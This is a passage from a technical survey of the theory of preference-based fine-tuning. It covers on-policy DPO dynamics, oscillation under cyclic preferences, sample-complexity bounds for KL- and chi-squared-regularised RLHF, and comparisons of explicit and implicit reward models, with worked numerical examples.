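REBEL's score peaks in the third round, as predicted, but then falls by less than one point. The test also measures answer quality, whereas the theoretical objection is that the policy no longer matches the target distribution.

Kim, Bai and colleagues ran only two rounds, using an 8-billion-parameter model. In each round, they replaced the preferred responses with the best of several new samples, as scored by a reward model. The second-round model beat the first-round model 52.1% of the time, and the first-round model beat ordinary DPO 52.7% of the time. The second-round model beat ordinary DPO 58.6% of the time, more than the 55% that the Bradley–Terry model would predict from the other two results. These gains are consistent with further progress,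 but better data could explain them even if updating the reference model had no benefit.

Self-rewarding training takes the reward from the policy itself. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the current policy's log-probability of a response as the reward for that response. They prove that the influence of the initial model's quality decays exponentially with the number of rounds, leaving an error of order 1/√n. But quality here means how much probability the model gives its most likely response. A round of exact optimisation raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalises. At β = 1, a model that starts with a 60/40 split between two responses gives the likelier one 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds, whether or not it is the better response.

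### Oscillation and collapse

The convergence theorem for on-policy DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without that assumption. They consider a single prompt, with unlimited comparisons and an exact refit in each round. The reference in each round is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), where α ranges from 0, which keeps the reference fixed, to 1, which replaces it with the current policy. A share s of the sampling distribution comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source.

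Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of α determines the outcome for DPO. Let u_t be the log-odds of one response against another, relative to the original reference policy, and let r be the difference in their rewards. Each exact refit gives

u_{t+1} = α · u_t + r/β.

For α below 1, the log-odds converge geometrically to r/(β(1 − α)), the optimum for regularisation strength β(1 − α). With β = 0.1 and α = 0.9, the effective strength is 0.01. At α = 1, the log-odds grow without limit. The value of s makes no difference.

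Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is independent of the sampling distribution only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For example, three responses can form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If the current policy favours A, most comparisons involve A, and C wins many of them. The next policy therefore shifts towards C, the one after that shifts towards B because B usually beats C, and so on.

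Suppose each response beats the next with probability ½ + m, and the reference policy and the fixed source are both uniform. The table gives the conditions for IPO and DPO, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The last column is for a fixed reference policy (α = 0), fully on-policy sampling (s = 1) and m = 0.1, meaning each response beats the next 60% of the time.

| Outcome | Condition | Values of β in the example |
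|---|---|---|
| IPO oscillates | α² + m²s²/(3β²) > 1 | below 0.058 |
| IPO converges from any start | α + s · ‖P − ½‖/(2β) < 1 | above 0.087 |
| DPO oscillates | α² + 16m²s²/(3β²) > 1 | below 0.23 |
| DPO converges from any start | α + s/(β · q² · σ′(B)) < 1 | no guarantee |

P is the matrix of win probabilities, and ‖P − ½‖ is the largest factor by which P − ½ can stretch a vector, which is √3 · m for this cycle. In the last condition, q is (1 − s) times the smallest probability in the fixed source, and B is the largest difference between implicit rewards that any allowed sampling distribution can produce. The two convergence conditions also apply to preferences without cycles.

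On-policy DPO with a fixed reference can therefore oscillate at ordinary settings. At β = 0.1, a cycle in which each response wins only 55% of the time is enough. In this example, replacing the reference completely makes the uniform policy unstable if any samples come from the current policy. A larger β, more samples from a fixed source and a smaller α all help. But the guarantee for DPO is very conservative, because even with α = 0 and half of the samples from a uniform source, it requires β above 72.

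Collapse requires a different kind of preference. Suppose the responses have a clear ranking, in which each does at least as well as the next against every opponent and strictly better against at least one. At α = 1, IPO with some samples from the fixed source eventually gives all the probability to the top response. For α below 1, the policy never collapses completely, but with a uniform reference policy the top response's probability eventually reaches at least

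1 − 1/(exp(s · δ/(2β(1 − α))) − 1).

Here δ is (1 − s) times the smallest average advantage of one response over the next against opponents from the fixed source. The bound approaches 1 as β(1 − α) approaches 0. Chen and colleagues conclude that more on-policy sampling increases collapse, but the exponent contains s(1 − s), so the bound is strongest when half of the samples come from the current policy.

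When the policy is highly concentrated at α = 0, repetition is not necessarily the cause. If the better of two responses wins 73% of comparisons, a single exact IPO fit at β = 0.1 gives that response 91% of the probability, and further rounds do not change this. At α = 0.9, repetition would raise it to almost 100%.

To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues simulated 3,000 rounds of IPO on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a public dataset with human ratings of responses. They used 118 cyclic sets of four responses and 4,924 sets with a clear ranking. Raising either α or s/β increased oscillation in the cyclic sets and concentration in the ranked sets. In one cyclic set, raising α from 0.45 to 0.9, or s/β from 0.4 to 8, turned convergence into oscillation.

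These simulations do not show how common cycles are among real judges. The researchers chose a rating criterion at random for each pair, so one pair might be compared on correctness and another on verbosity. This can create cycles even if every judge is consistent. The language-model experiments on on-policy DPO, by contrast, used reward models that give each response a single score, so the preferences cannot form a cycle. Their steady improvement over three to five rounds is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in training with human judges who disagree.

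## How many comparisons KL-regularised learning needs

If a developer can solve every optimisation problem exactly, only the n comparisons limit the policy. The number of comparisons needed for an error of at most ε then depends on which gap the developer wants to reduce.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied the reward gap for a linear reward model with d features. With n comparisons, their best method has a gap of order √(d/n), so reaching a gap of ε takes about d/ε² comparisons, and halving the gap takes four times as many. Early analyses of the KL-regularised objective also gave 1/ε² because they bounded the regularised gap by a multiple of the reward error. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, improved this to about 1/(βε) when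 ε is smaller than β, the weight on the KL penalty.

### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

Take a single prompt, and let F(r) = β · log Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) be the highest value of the regularised objective for a reward r. Let r̂ be the learned reward and π̂ its optimal policy. On the learned reward, π̂ achieves F(r̂). Replacing r̂ by the true reward r* changes its value by the average reward difference, so

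J(π̂) = F(r̂) + E_π̂[r* − r̂].

The best possible value is J(π_β) = F(r*). The derivative of F with respect to r(y), evaluated at r̂, is π̂(y). The right-hand side above is therefore the tangent to F at r̂, evaluated at r*, and the regularised gap is the distance between F and this tangent. The linear terms cancel, leaving

J(π_β) − J(π̂) = Var(r̂ − r*)/(2β).

The variance is over responses from π_mid, the optimal policy for some reward between r̂ and r*. Zhao and colleagues prove a version with a slightly larger constant.

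If no reward error exceeds δ, the gap is at most δ²/(2β). Since δ² falls like 1/n, the gap falls like 1/(βn). The older bound of 2δ still holds and is the smaller one when δ exceeds 4β. Leaving out constants, the number of comparisons is therefore

n ≈ 1/(ε · max{ε, β}).

(The two statistical terms in the bounds by Nika and colleagues, √(d/n) and d/(βn), are these two rates.)

| Target ε | 1/ε² | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
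|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The regimes cross at ε = β. At β = 0.01, the penalty saves nothing until the target error is below 0.01.

No method can do better in the worst case. Zhao and colleagues consider M prompts with two responses each, where one response has reward ½ + c and the other ½. Finding the better response takes about 1/c² ratings per prompt, or M/c² in total. A learner that cannot tell the responses apart loses about c²/β if c is small compared with β, and about c otherwise. Setting this loss equal to ε gives a lower bound of about M/(βε) ratings in the first case and M/ε² in the second. They prove the same lower bound for comparisons.

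### The reward gap does not shrink as fast

The fast rate applies only to the regularised gap. In the earlier two-response example at β = 1, suppose judges compare the same pair n times. With exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO both return a policy that picks each response with probability equal to the fraction of comparisons it won. The average regularised gap is about 1/(2n), but the policy's expected reward is typically 0.44/√n above or below that of π_β.

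| Comparisons | Average regularised gap | Typical change in reward | Regularisation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.0004 | 0.27 |

Reducing the last column requires a smaller β. In the worst case, a reward gap of ε requires a β of order ε, so 1/(βε) becomes 1/ε² again. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point for sequences of decisions, and also proves that a very strong penalty makes data unnecessary. At β = 10, the untrained 50/50 policy in the example has a regularised gap of only 0.0125, although it misses half the available reward.

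### Two-stage sampling and logarithmic regret

The variance formula depends on errors under π_mid, but a reward model is accurate mainly on responses like those in its data. To deal with this, the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues collects data in two stages:

1. Draw about D²/β² comparisons from the reference policy, fit a reward model, and compute its regularised optimum π₁.
2. Draw about 1/(βε) comparisons from π₁ and refit the reward model to all the data.

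The coverage measure D² is the largest factor by which the squared error on any single response can exceed the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. For a linear model with d features, D² is of order d at best. After stage 1, the reward error is at most about β on every response. The probabilities of a response under π₁ and π_mid then differ by a factor of at most e⁴ (about 55), so the new data cover π_mid well.

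Coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it, as in on-policy DPO. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each stage takes 10,000 comparisons. If coverage multiplied the second term, the total would be about a million. But stage 1 takes 10,000 comparisons whatever the target error, so the total grows like 1/ε only when ε is below β/D², which is 0.001 here. Halving β quadruples the number of comparisons in stage 1. Learning from comparisons instead of numerical ratings multiplies the number of samples needed in both stages by a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward.

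In simulations with five possible responses, splitting the data equally between the two stages gave a much smaller regularised gap than drawing all of it from the reference policy.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the coverage assumption for a learner that updates its policy after every response. Regret here is the sum of the regularised gaps over T rounds. If the gap in round t is about 1/√t, the regret is about 2√T. If the gap is about 1/(βt), the regret is about log(T)/β. At β = 0.1, a million rounds give a regret of about 2,000 at the slower rate and 144 at the faster one. After 10,000 rounds, the regrets are closer, at about 200 and 98.

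Their optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of unfamiliar responses, so that the estimate is unlikely to be below the true reward. When all errors are overestimates, the mean squared error under π_mid is no larger than under the learned policy. The learned policy generates the next response, so responses with large errors soon appear in the data. The full bound also depends on the size and complexity of the reward function class. The analysis assumes numerical rewards, though the researchers expect it to extend to comparisons.

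### Covering every policy or only the target

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot sample responses it is uncertain about, so theorems about offline data assume one of two kinds of coverage. All-policy coverage requires the data to represent the responses of every policy the method might return. Single-policy coverage is a much weaker condition because it requires this only for the target policy.

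A single decision with many rare responses shows the difference. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) uses such a construction. In a simplified version, the reference policy gives one main response half the time and otherwise picks uniformly from 5,000 rare responses. The main response succeeds 75% of the time and each rare one 50%. The data consist of 10,000 sampled responses, each marked as a success or failure, so each rare response appears about once.

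About 24% of the rare responses succeed every time they appear, so their estimated reward is 1. At β = 0.1, the regularised optimum for these estimates puts 74% of its probability on these lucky responses. This policy's true success rate is 56%, below the reference policy's 62.5% and the 73% that the regularised optimum for the true rewards would achieve.

The target policy never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of 1.85, so single-policy coverage is excellent. All-policy coverage is poor, because a policy that always gave one rare response would raise that response's probability by a factor of 10,000. More data doesn't help if the number of rare responses grows with the dataset. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for learning from comparisons without a KL penalty. For every dataset size n above 1, there are problems in which always choosing the response with the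 highest estimated reward leaves an expected reward gap of at least 0.1.

Pessimism avoids this by subtracting a penalty from each estimate, with larger penalties for responses that have fewer samples. In the example, a standard penalty at 95% confidence lowers the estimate by 0.1 for the main response and by 7 for a response seen once. The policy then almost always gives the main response, and its regularised gap is 0.008 instead of 0.24.

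*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pessimistic method achieves the fast rate with single-policy coverage. The proof mirrors the one for optimism. When all the errors are underestimates, moving from the learned reward towards the true one shifts probability to the responses with the largest errors. The mean squared error is therefore largest under the target policy, which the data cover.

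They also prove that the number of samples needed offline grows at least in proportion to the coverage factor C, the largest ratio of target to reference probability. The lower bound is C · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²}, times a factor for the size of the reward class. For rewards between 0 and 1, C can be as large as e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Replacing the KL penalty in DPO

DPO has no separate reward estimate from which to subtract a penalty, and the earlier one-label example showed that its KL penalty may not limit the policy at all. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak for RLHF as well, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. At β = 0.1, raising a response's probability from 0.01% to 50% adds about 0.39 to the penalty. Overestimating that response's reward by 1 adds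 0.5 to the policy's average estimated reward, which outweighs the penalty.

Huang and colleagues use the χ² divergence instead, which grows with the ratio itself. The quantity that matters is the average ratio

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

which is one plus the χ² divergence. With a penalty of (β/2) · C(π), the same change costs about 125.

The reason this works is that C(π) also limits how wrong the estimated reward of a policy can be. Let s² be the mean squared reward error on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in a policy's expected reward is at most

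√C(π) · s ≤ (β/2) · C(π) + s²/(2β).

The penalty cancels the part of the error that depends on the policy. If π̂ maximises the estimated reward minus the penalty, then for any policy π

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ β · C(π) + s²/β.

Here V is the true expected reward. Choosing β = s/√C(π) makes the bound 2s · √C(π), which is of order √(C(π)/n). The only coverage term in the bound is that of π, even though π̂ could have been any policy. (With comparisons, s² must refer to reward differences, which changes the constants.) Unlike the fast KL rates, this bound applies to true reward, but reaching error ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons and a β that shrinks as the dataset grows.

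The resulting method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), combines the χ² and KL penalties and changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z by z + log z, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), so that the loss on a pair is

−log σ(β · [z_w + log z_w − z_l − log z_l]).

The z term provides the pessimism. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation of a DPO-style loss requires.

Another proposed remedy adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards high likelihood on sampled responses. Huang and colleagues show that its guarantee fails unless the set of allowed policies is convex, which is again not true of language models. χPO is also limited, because it assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can succeed for general preferences with single-policy coverage alone.

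For χ²-type penalties, the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues bounds the penalised gap at order 1/(βn), with no coverage factor. This matches the term s²/β above. Coverage appears instead in β · C(π), which bounds the regularisation bias. In their simulations, gaps under the KL penalty were clearly larger when the reference policy had poor coverage, but under the χ² penalty coverage hardly mattered once there were enough samples.

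### Matching bounds for single responses

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, nearly settle the offline question for S prompts with A possible responses each, no shared features, and noisy numerical rewards. Up to logarithms, the best achievable regularised gap is

min{S·A·C/(βn), √(S·A·C/n)},

and a pessimistic method achieves it at every β. With S = 100, A = 10, C = 10 and a million samples, the regimes meet at β = 0.1, where the bound is 0.1. At β = 1 it falls to 0.01, and below β = 0.1 it stays at 0.1.

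An earlier result for learning without pessimism has the fast rate but an extra factor of e^(1/β). With language models, the same prompt almost never recurs often enough for a bound with S · A to be useful. The versions for general reward classes replace S · A with a measure of the class's size, but their upper and lower bounds do not quite match.

### Sequences of decisions

Results for sequences with random outcomes followed in October and November 2026. They matter more for conversations or tool use, where the model cannot predict what comes next, than for writing a single answer, where each token extends the text predictably.

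In *Sharp Sample Complexity*, Liu assumes a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. With K state–action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, the number of samples needed is, up to logarithms,

K · H³/(ε · max{ε, β}),

when ε is not too large. No method can do better, even if it chooses where to sample. The best earlier fast rate contained H⁵. The factor H³ arises because a trajectory can return to the same state many times and repeat the same error. Without such returns, the leading error for large samples grows only like H², and simulations gave exponents of about 3.0 with returns and 2.1 without them.

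Offline data are harder to use. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) analyses Q-learning, which updates its value estimates one observed step at a time. Without pessimism, Q-learning achieves the 1/ε rate, but the bound contains e^(H(H+1)/β), which is about 6 × 10⁴⁷ for ten steps at β = 1. With pessimism, the bound is H⁷ · S · A · C/(βε), where S is now the number of states and A the number of actions.

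Liu's offline paper proves a lower bound of K · C · H³/(ε · max{ε, β}) and gives a pessimistic method that matches it when β is at least 1.4H. With a penalty this strong, the optimal policy at most roughly doubles the probability of any action. For smaller β, the general guarantee contains H⁴. The constants are so large that, at the sample sizes Liu simulated, the bounds exceed the loss from keeping the reference policy.

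The offline paper also shows that random outcomes weaken the reference policy's coverage. If outcomes are predictable and the length is fixed, the optimal policy gives any trajectory at most e^(H/β) times its reference probability. With random outcomes, Liu proves only that an event with probability p under the optimal policy has probability at least

e^(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β)

under the reference policy. At β = 10H, an event that occurs in 1% of the optimal policy's trajectories must occur in at least 0.9% of the reference policy's if outcomes are predictable, but the guarantee is only 0.05% if they are random. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, and for β of at least H it can increase the number of samples by a power of 1/ε.

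### The number of prompts

Even with a perfect reward model, training on a limited set of prompts introduces error. Li, Yi and colleagues study this error on its own in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (January 2026). In their setting, n is the number of prompts, the true rewards are available for every response, and both the reward and the policy's logits are linear in the same features. They set β = 1, which is equivalent to dividing the reward by β.

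They bound the regularised gap on new prompts by the following orders, leaving out logarithms. T is the number of training steps.

| Policy | Bound | Steps to match the first row at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum on the training prompts | n^(−1/2) | – |
| Gradient ascent | n^(−1/2) + T^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Stochastic gradient ascent | n^(−1/2) + T^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |

Halving the first term takes four times as many prompts, while halving the optimisation term takes 16 times as many steps with full gradients or 256 times as many with stochastic gradients. The guarantee applies to the step with the smallest full gradient, and ordinary training does not identify that step.

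The bounds rest on an assumption about coverage. The part of any response's features that lies outside the directions seen in training must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. Under this assumption, the true dependence on n is much better than n^(−1/2). The gradient of the objective on the training prompts is

V(θ) · (θ* − θ),

where θ* is the ideal parameter vector and V(θ) is the average covariance of the features under the current policy. At an exact optimum the gradient is zero, so θ can differ from θ* only in directions that the training prompts do not cover. The reward error on a new response is then of order 1/n, and by the quadratic argument the regularised gap is of order 1/n². The same reasoning improves T^(−1/4) to 1/T, provided that V(θ) does not become too small in any covered direction.

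Li and colleagues get n^(−1/2) because their proof compares the average objective on the training prompts with the average on all prompts. Part of this difference arises because some prompts offer more reward than others, which affects both the trained and ideal policies. They report the same order in simulations with 24 and 32 features. If so, the uncovered part of the features shrinks more slowly in those simulations than the theorem assumes.

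If the prompts cover every direction, θ* is the only optimum. The paper proves that they do so with high probability once n exceeds a threshold roughly proportional to the number of features. Once every direction is covered, more prompts do not improve the exact solution. With a learned reward model, the policy would instead converge to the optimum for the learned reward.

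## A sparse reward that RLHF learns from fewer comparisons than DPO

Most of the bounds so far treat a response as a single choice, in which case a reward model and DPO with the same features reach the same solution from the same data. Language models generate responses one token at a time, and Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO need more comparisons than RLHF, even when both models can represent their targets. Their construction uses a sparse reward, which depends on only a few of many features.

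### What a policy has to learn about each token

A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so its probabilities must reflect what is likely to follow. For a response of two tokens, a and then b, the regularised optimum satisfies

β · log(π_β(a)/π_ref(a)) = V(a) − β · log Z, where V(a) = β · log E[exp(r*(a, b)/β)].

The expectation is over second tokens drawn from the reference policy. V(a), the value of the first token, is a kind of average of the rewards that can follow it, and it gives more weight to high rewards as β falls. For longer responses, the same formula applies repeatedly, backwards from the last token.

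Suppose the reward is 1 if the second token is "good" and 0 otherwise. The reference policy picks first tokens A and B equally often, but continues with "good" 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. The reward does not depend on the first token, yet the regularised optimum picks A 68% of the time at β = 1 and 90% of the time at β = 0.1. A reward model can therefore ignore the first token, but a policy has to learn how often to pick A, which depends on the reference policy.

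The implicit reward of the second token is r*(a, b) − V(a), so V(a) cancels when we add the implicit rewards over the whole response. DPO's implicit reward for a complete response is therefore no more complicated than the true reward. But the policy has to represent each token's implicit reward separately, and V(a) may depend on many features even when the true reward depends on few.

### The two-token task

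Shi and colleagues turn this into a task with d features per token. The true reward is

r*(a, b) = β · [s · ψ(a) + ψ₁(a, b)].

Only k of the d weights in the vector s are nonzero. The first feature of the second token also depends on the first token, and is given by ψ₁(a, b) = ψ₁(b) + g · ψ(a), where g can have d nonzero weights.

The reward model adds up a linear score for each token. It matches the true reward with the sparse weights s on the first token and a weight of 1 on ψ₁. In the policy, g · ψ(a) does not affect the choice of the second token, because it is the same for every b and cancels in the softmax. It must be included in the first token's score instead, so the policy's first-token weights become s + g, which are generally all nonzero.

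The error measure is the mean squared error in the predicted reward differences over the n comparisons. Leaving out constants, the bounds are

- RLHF with at most k nonzero weights: k · log d/n
- RLHF with an ℓ1 penalty: √(k · log d/n)
- DPO: d/n.

The two RLHF bounds rest on results in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025). Enforcing the exact limit means searching over every set of k features, of which there are about 10⁸⁵ when d = 1,000 and k = 50. The ℓ1 method instead adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which pushes many weights to zero and is easy to compute. DPO achieves its rate with ordinary maximum likelihood, and Shi and colleagues prove that no estimator does better in the worst case once n is of order d² · log d.

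RLHF's advantage comes entirely from using the reward's sparsity. Ordinary reward-model training, which puts no limit or penalty on the weights, also has an error of order d/n in this task.

### How large the separation is

The table uses d = 1,000 and k = 50, so 5% of the weights are nonzero.

| Comparisons | RLHF, exact limit | RLHF, ℓ1 penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1 |
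| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00035 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| 7,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.00014 |

With the exact limit, RLHF's bound is about a third of DPO's. Yao and colleagues prove a slightly sharper rate, k · log(d/k)/n, which raises the advantage to a factor of 6.7. At a fixed sparsity of 5%, this factor does not depend on d. It becomes very large only if the relevant features are a tiny share of the total. With k = 50 and a million features, it is about 2,000.

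Constants can outweigh a factor of 6.7. When the features and weights have length at most 1, the constant in Yao and colleagues' bound for the exact limit is about 1,280, while DPO's actual error is only four to five times d/n by standard large-sample theory. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an advantage for RLHF at this size, although the true constant for RLHF is probably much smaller.

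The ℓ1 column is a bigger problem because it covers the only one of the two RLHF methods that is practical to run. Its bound is below d/n only when n is less than d²/(k · log d), or about 2,900 here. DPO's lower bound applies only from about 6.9 million comparisons, where the ℓ1 bound is about 50 times larger than d/n. These two ranges of n do not overlap for any realistic d and k. The formal theorem in the appendix has the same rates, so as stated the bounds separate RLHF from DPO only for the exact limit.

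A practical method can still match the rate of the exact limit in this task. Yao and colleagues also prove a faster ℓ1 rate of k · log d/n, which holds if the comparisons vary enough in the directions that matter. The formal theorem by Shi and colleagues assumes much less variation, of order 1/d in every direction, so the condition fails. But multiplying every feature by √d and dividing every weight by √d leaves all the rewards unchanged and raises the variation to order one. The faster rate then applies, up to constants, with an ℓ1 penalty about √d times weaker than the one Shi and colleagues use.

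### What the lower bound assumes about DPO

DPO's lower bound takes the worst case over all dense weight vectors s + g, as if g were unknown. But g is part of the feature map, which both methods have, and the sparse reward learner relies on it. A DPO learner could use it too, by searching only for first-token weights that differ from g in at most k entries. It would then choose from the same reward functions as RLHF and achieve the same rate.

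The theorem therefore compares a reward learner that exploits sparsity with a DPO learner that does not. Sparsity is still easier to exploit in a reward model, where it is simple to count the nonzero weights. The matching constraint on a policy depends on how the reference policy's continuations affect the value of each token, which would be very hard to compute for responses of hundreds of tokens.

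Two other restrictive assumptions are that the second token repeats the first in every comparison and that both methods are given the correct second-token weights. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not extend directly to three or more tokens, but they expect the intuition to hold.

They also bound the regularised gap of the resulting policies. With the exact limit, their upper bound for RLHF is of order √(d · k · log d/n), and their lower bound for DPO is of order d²/n. In the example, with 6.9 million comparisons, these are 0.22 and 0.14. RLHF's upper bound is above DPO's lower bound, so the two bounds do not show that RLHF has the smaller gap. The quadratic argument from the previous section improves RLHF's bound to d · k · log d/n, or 0.05, which restores the threefold advantage.

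### Whether real rewards are sparse

Shi and colleagues support the sparsity assumption with a measurement by Yao and colleagues. Yao and colleagues froze the language model Llama-3.2-1B and trained only a final layer of 2,048 weights as a reward model. With an ℓ1 penalty, 4.2% to 4.5% of the weights were nonzero after training on 800 comparisons, and 7.2% to 7.5% after 3,200.

These percentages describe the fitted weights, and an ℓ1 penalty produces zeros whether or not the true reward is sparse. The penalty was half as strong in the larger runs, which helps explain why the share rose, and the share might rise further with more data. The penalty improved accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3%. But a model with 2,048 weights and 800 comparisons is likely to overfit, so other kinds of regularisation might have helped too. When the researchers trained all the layers, the gain was only 0.9%.

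### Explicit and implicit rewards in language models

Shi and colleagues tested this directly in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, which used the public safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and three random seeds. All the models ranked at least 85% of their training pairs correctly, but the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

This result agrees with the predicted direction, but the reward model had no sparsity limit or ℓ1 penalty. The two-token theory gives both methods the same rate when the reward model is trained without either. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reward models need less data, but it does not test whether sparsity is the reason. Both methods also used the same training settings, which the researchers had not tuned extensively.

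In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested six larger models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each as an explicit reward model and as an implicit one, using the same data and loss. The table gives the average share of pairs that each type ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
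| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

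The first row shows a large gap in the direction that Shi and colleagues predict, and they cite this work in support. But the experiment tests only the direction, because it does not vary the number of comparisons or relevant features. The maths results fit the sparsity explanation poorly. Both types of reward were almost perfect on new pairs from the same dataset, so they had enough data for that task, but the implicit reward did little better than chance on maths problems from other sources.

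Razin and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact tokens in a response than explicit rewards do. This is easiest to see when responses are one token long and training changes only the model's last layer. That layer has a separate set of weights for each token, and each comparison changes only the weights of the two tokens being compared. Tokens that never appear in the data keep their old weights, so the implicit reward ranks pairs of them no better than chance, however many comparisons the data contains. An explicit reward model has one set of weights for all responses, so it can generalise if similar responses have similar internal representations.

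In a test using responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. More comparisons with the same wordings would not fix this, whereas DPO's disadvantage in the two-token task shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

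Razin and colleagues also object that the sparse construction needs unusual reward models and an estimator tailored to one particular reward. One of their experiments suggests that the value of early tokens is not always hard to learn. They trained a billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, although the implicit reward's policy never generated a correct cycle. The formula for V(a) helps explain this. If the reference policy completes a correct answer, with reward 1, only once in a million attempts after any first token, then V(a) is about 0.0000017 at β = 1, so the policy has almost nothing to learn about that token beyond the reward itself.

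A comparison on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, is consistent with the chat results. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO scored 55.4%, while an explicit Skywork reward model of the same size scored 64.7%. The two models were trained on different data, so this is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, controlled the training data and found almost no difference between an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit one on new pairs from the same dataset, where the explicit model did better in 52% of runs. On other datasets it did better in over 90% of runs, with an average advantage of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they used different learning rates and numbers of passes for the two methods,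 so some of the gap in other experiments may depend on the training settings.

The difference in accuracy also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues continued training a 2-billion-parameter DPO model on new responses, labelled by either the explicit or the implicit reward model. Over two rounds, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

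## Models that cannot represent the best policy or the true reward

With unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, only the regularisation bias and the class error remain. The class error depends on what the models can express and on which of the available policies a method picks, and RLHF and DPO can pick different ones.

### Bounds for rewards that no linear model fits

Nika and colleagues suppose that the closest linear reward differs from the true one by at most ε_app on any response. Their bound for RLHF then gains a constant 2ε_app, because the regularised gap is at most twice the largest reward error. More data do not reduce this term. The bound for DPO gains

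min{2ε_app, O(β · KL(π_θ* ‖ π_β))},

where π_θ* is the log-linear policy with the highest regularised objective. If the policy features can express π_β, the KL divergence is zero and DPO has no class error, since it never uses the reward model. If they cannot, Nika and colleagues argue that the term still vanishes when β shrinks like 1/√n, provided that the KL divergence stays bounded.

An example that Shi and colleagues built for another purpose contradicts this last claim. Three responses, A, B and C, have rewards 1, 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each with probability 1/3. The policy is log-linear, and the features of C are the average of those of A and B. The logits of A, B and C are therefore u, −u and 0 up to a constant, where u is the only free parameter. The policy almost always picks A when u is large and positive, and B when u is large and negative, so the class contains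 nearly perfect policies.

DPO does not find them. If judges compare each pair equally often, A's wins over C raise u as much as B's wins over C lower it, so u stays at 0. The policy still picks C a third of the time, whatever β is.

| β | Regularised gap of the best allowed policy | Regularised gap of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.33 |

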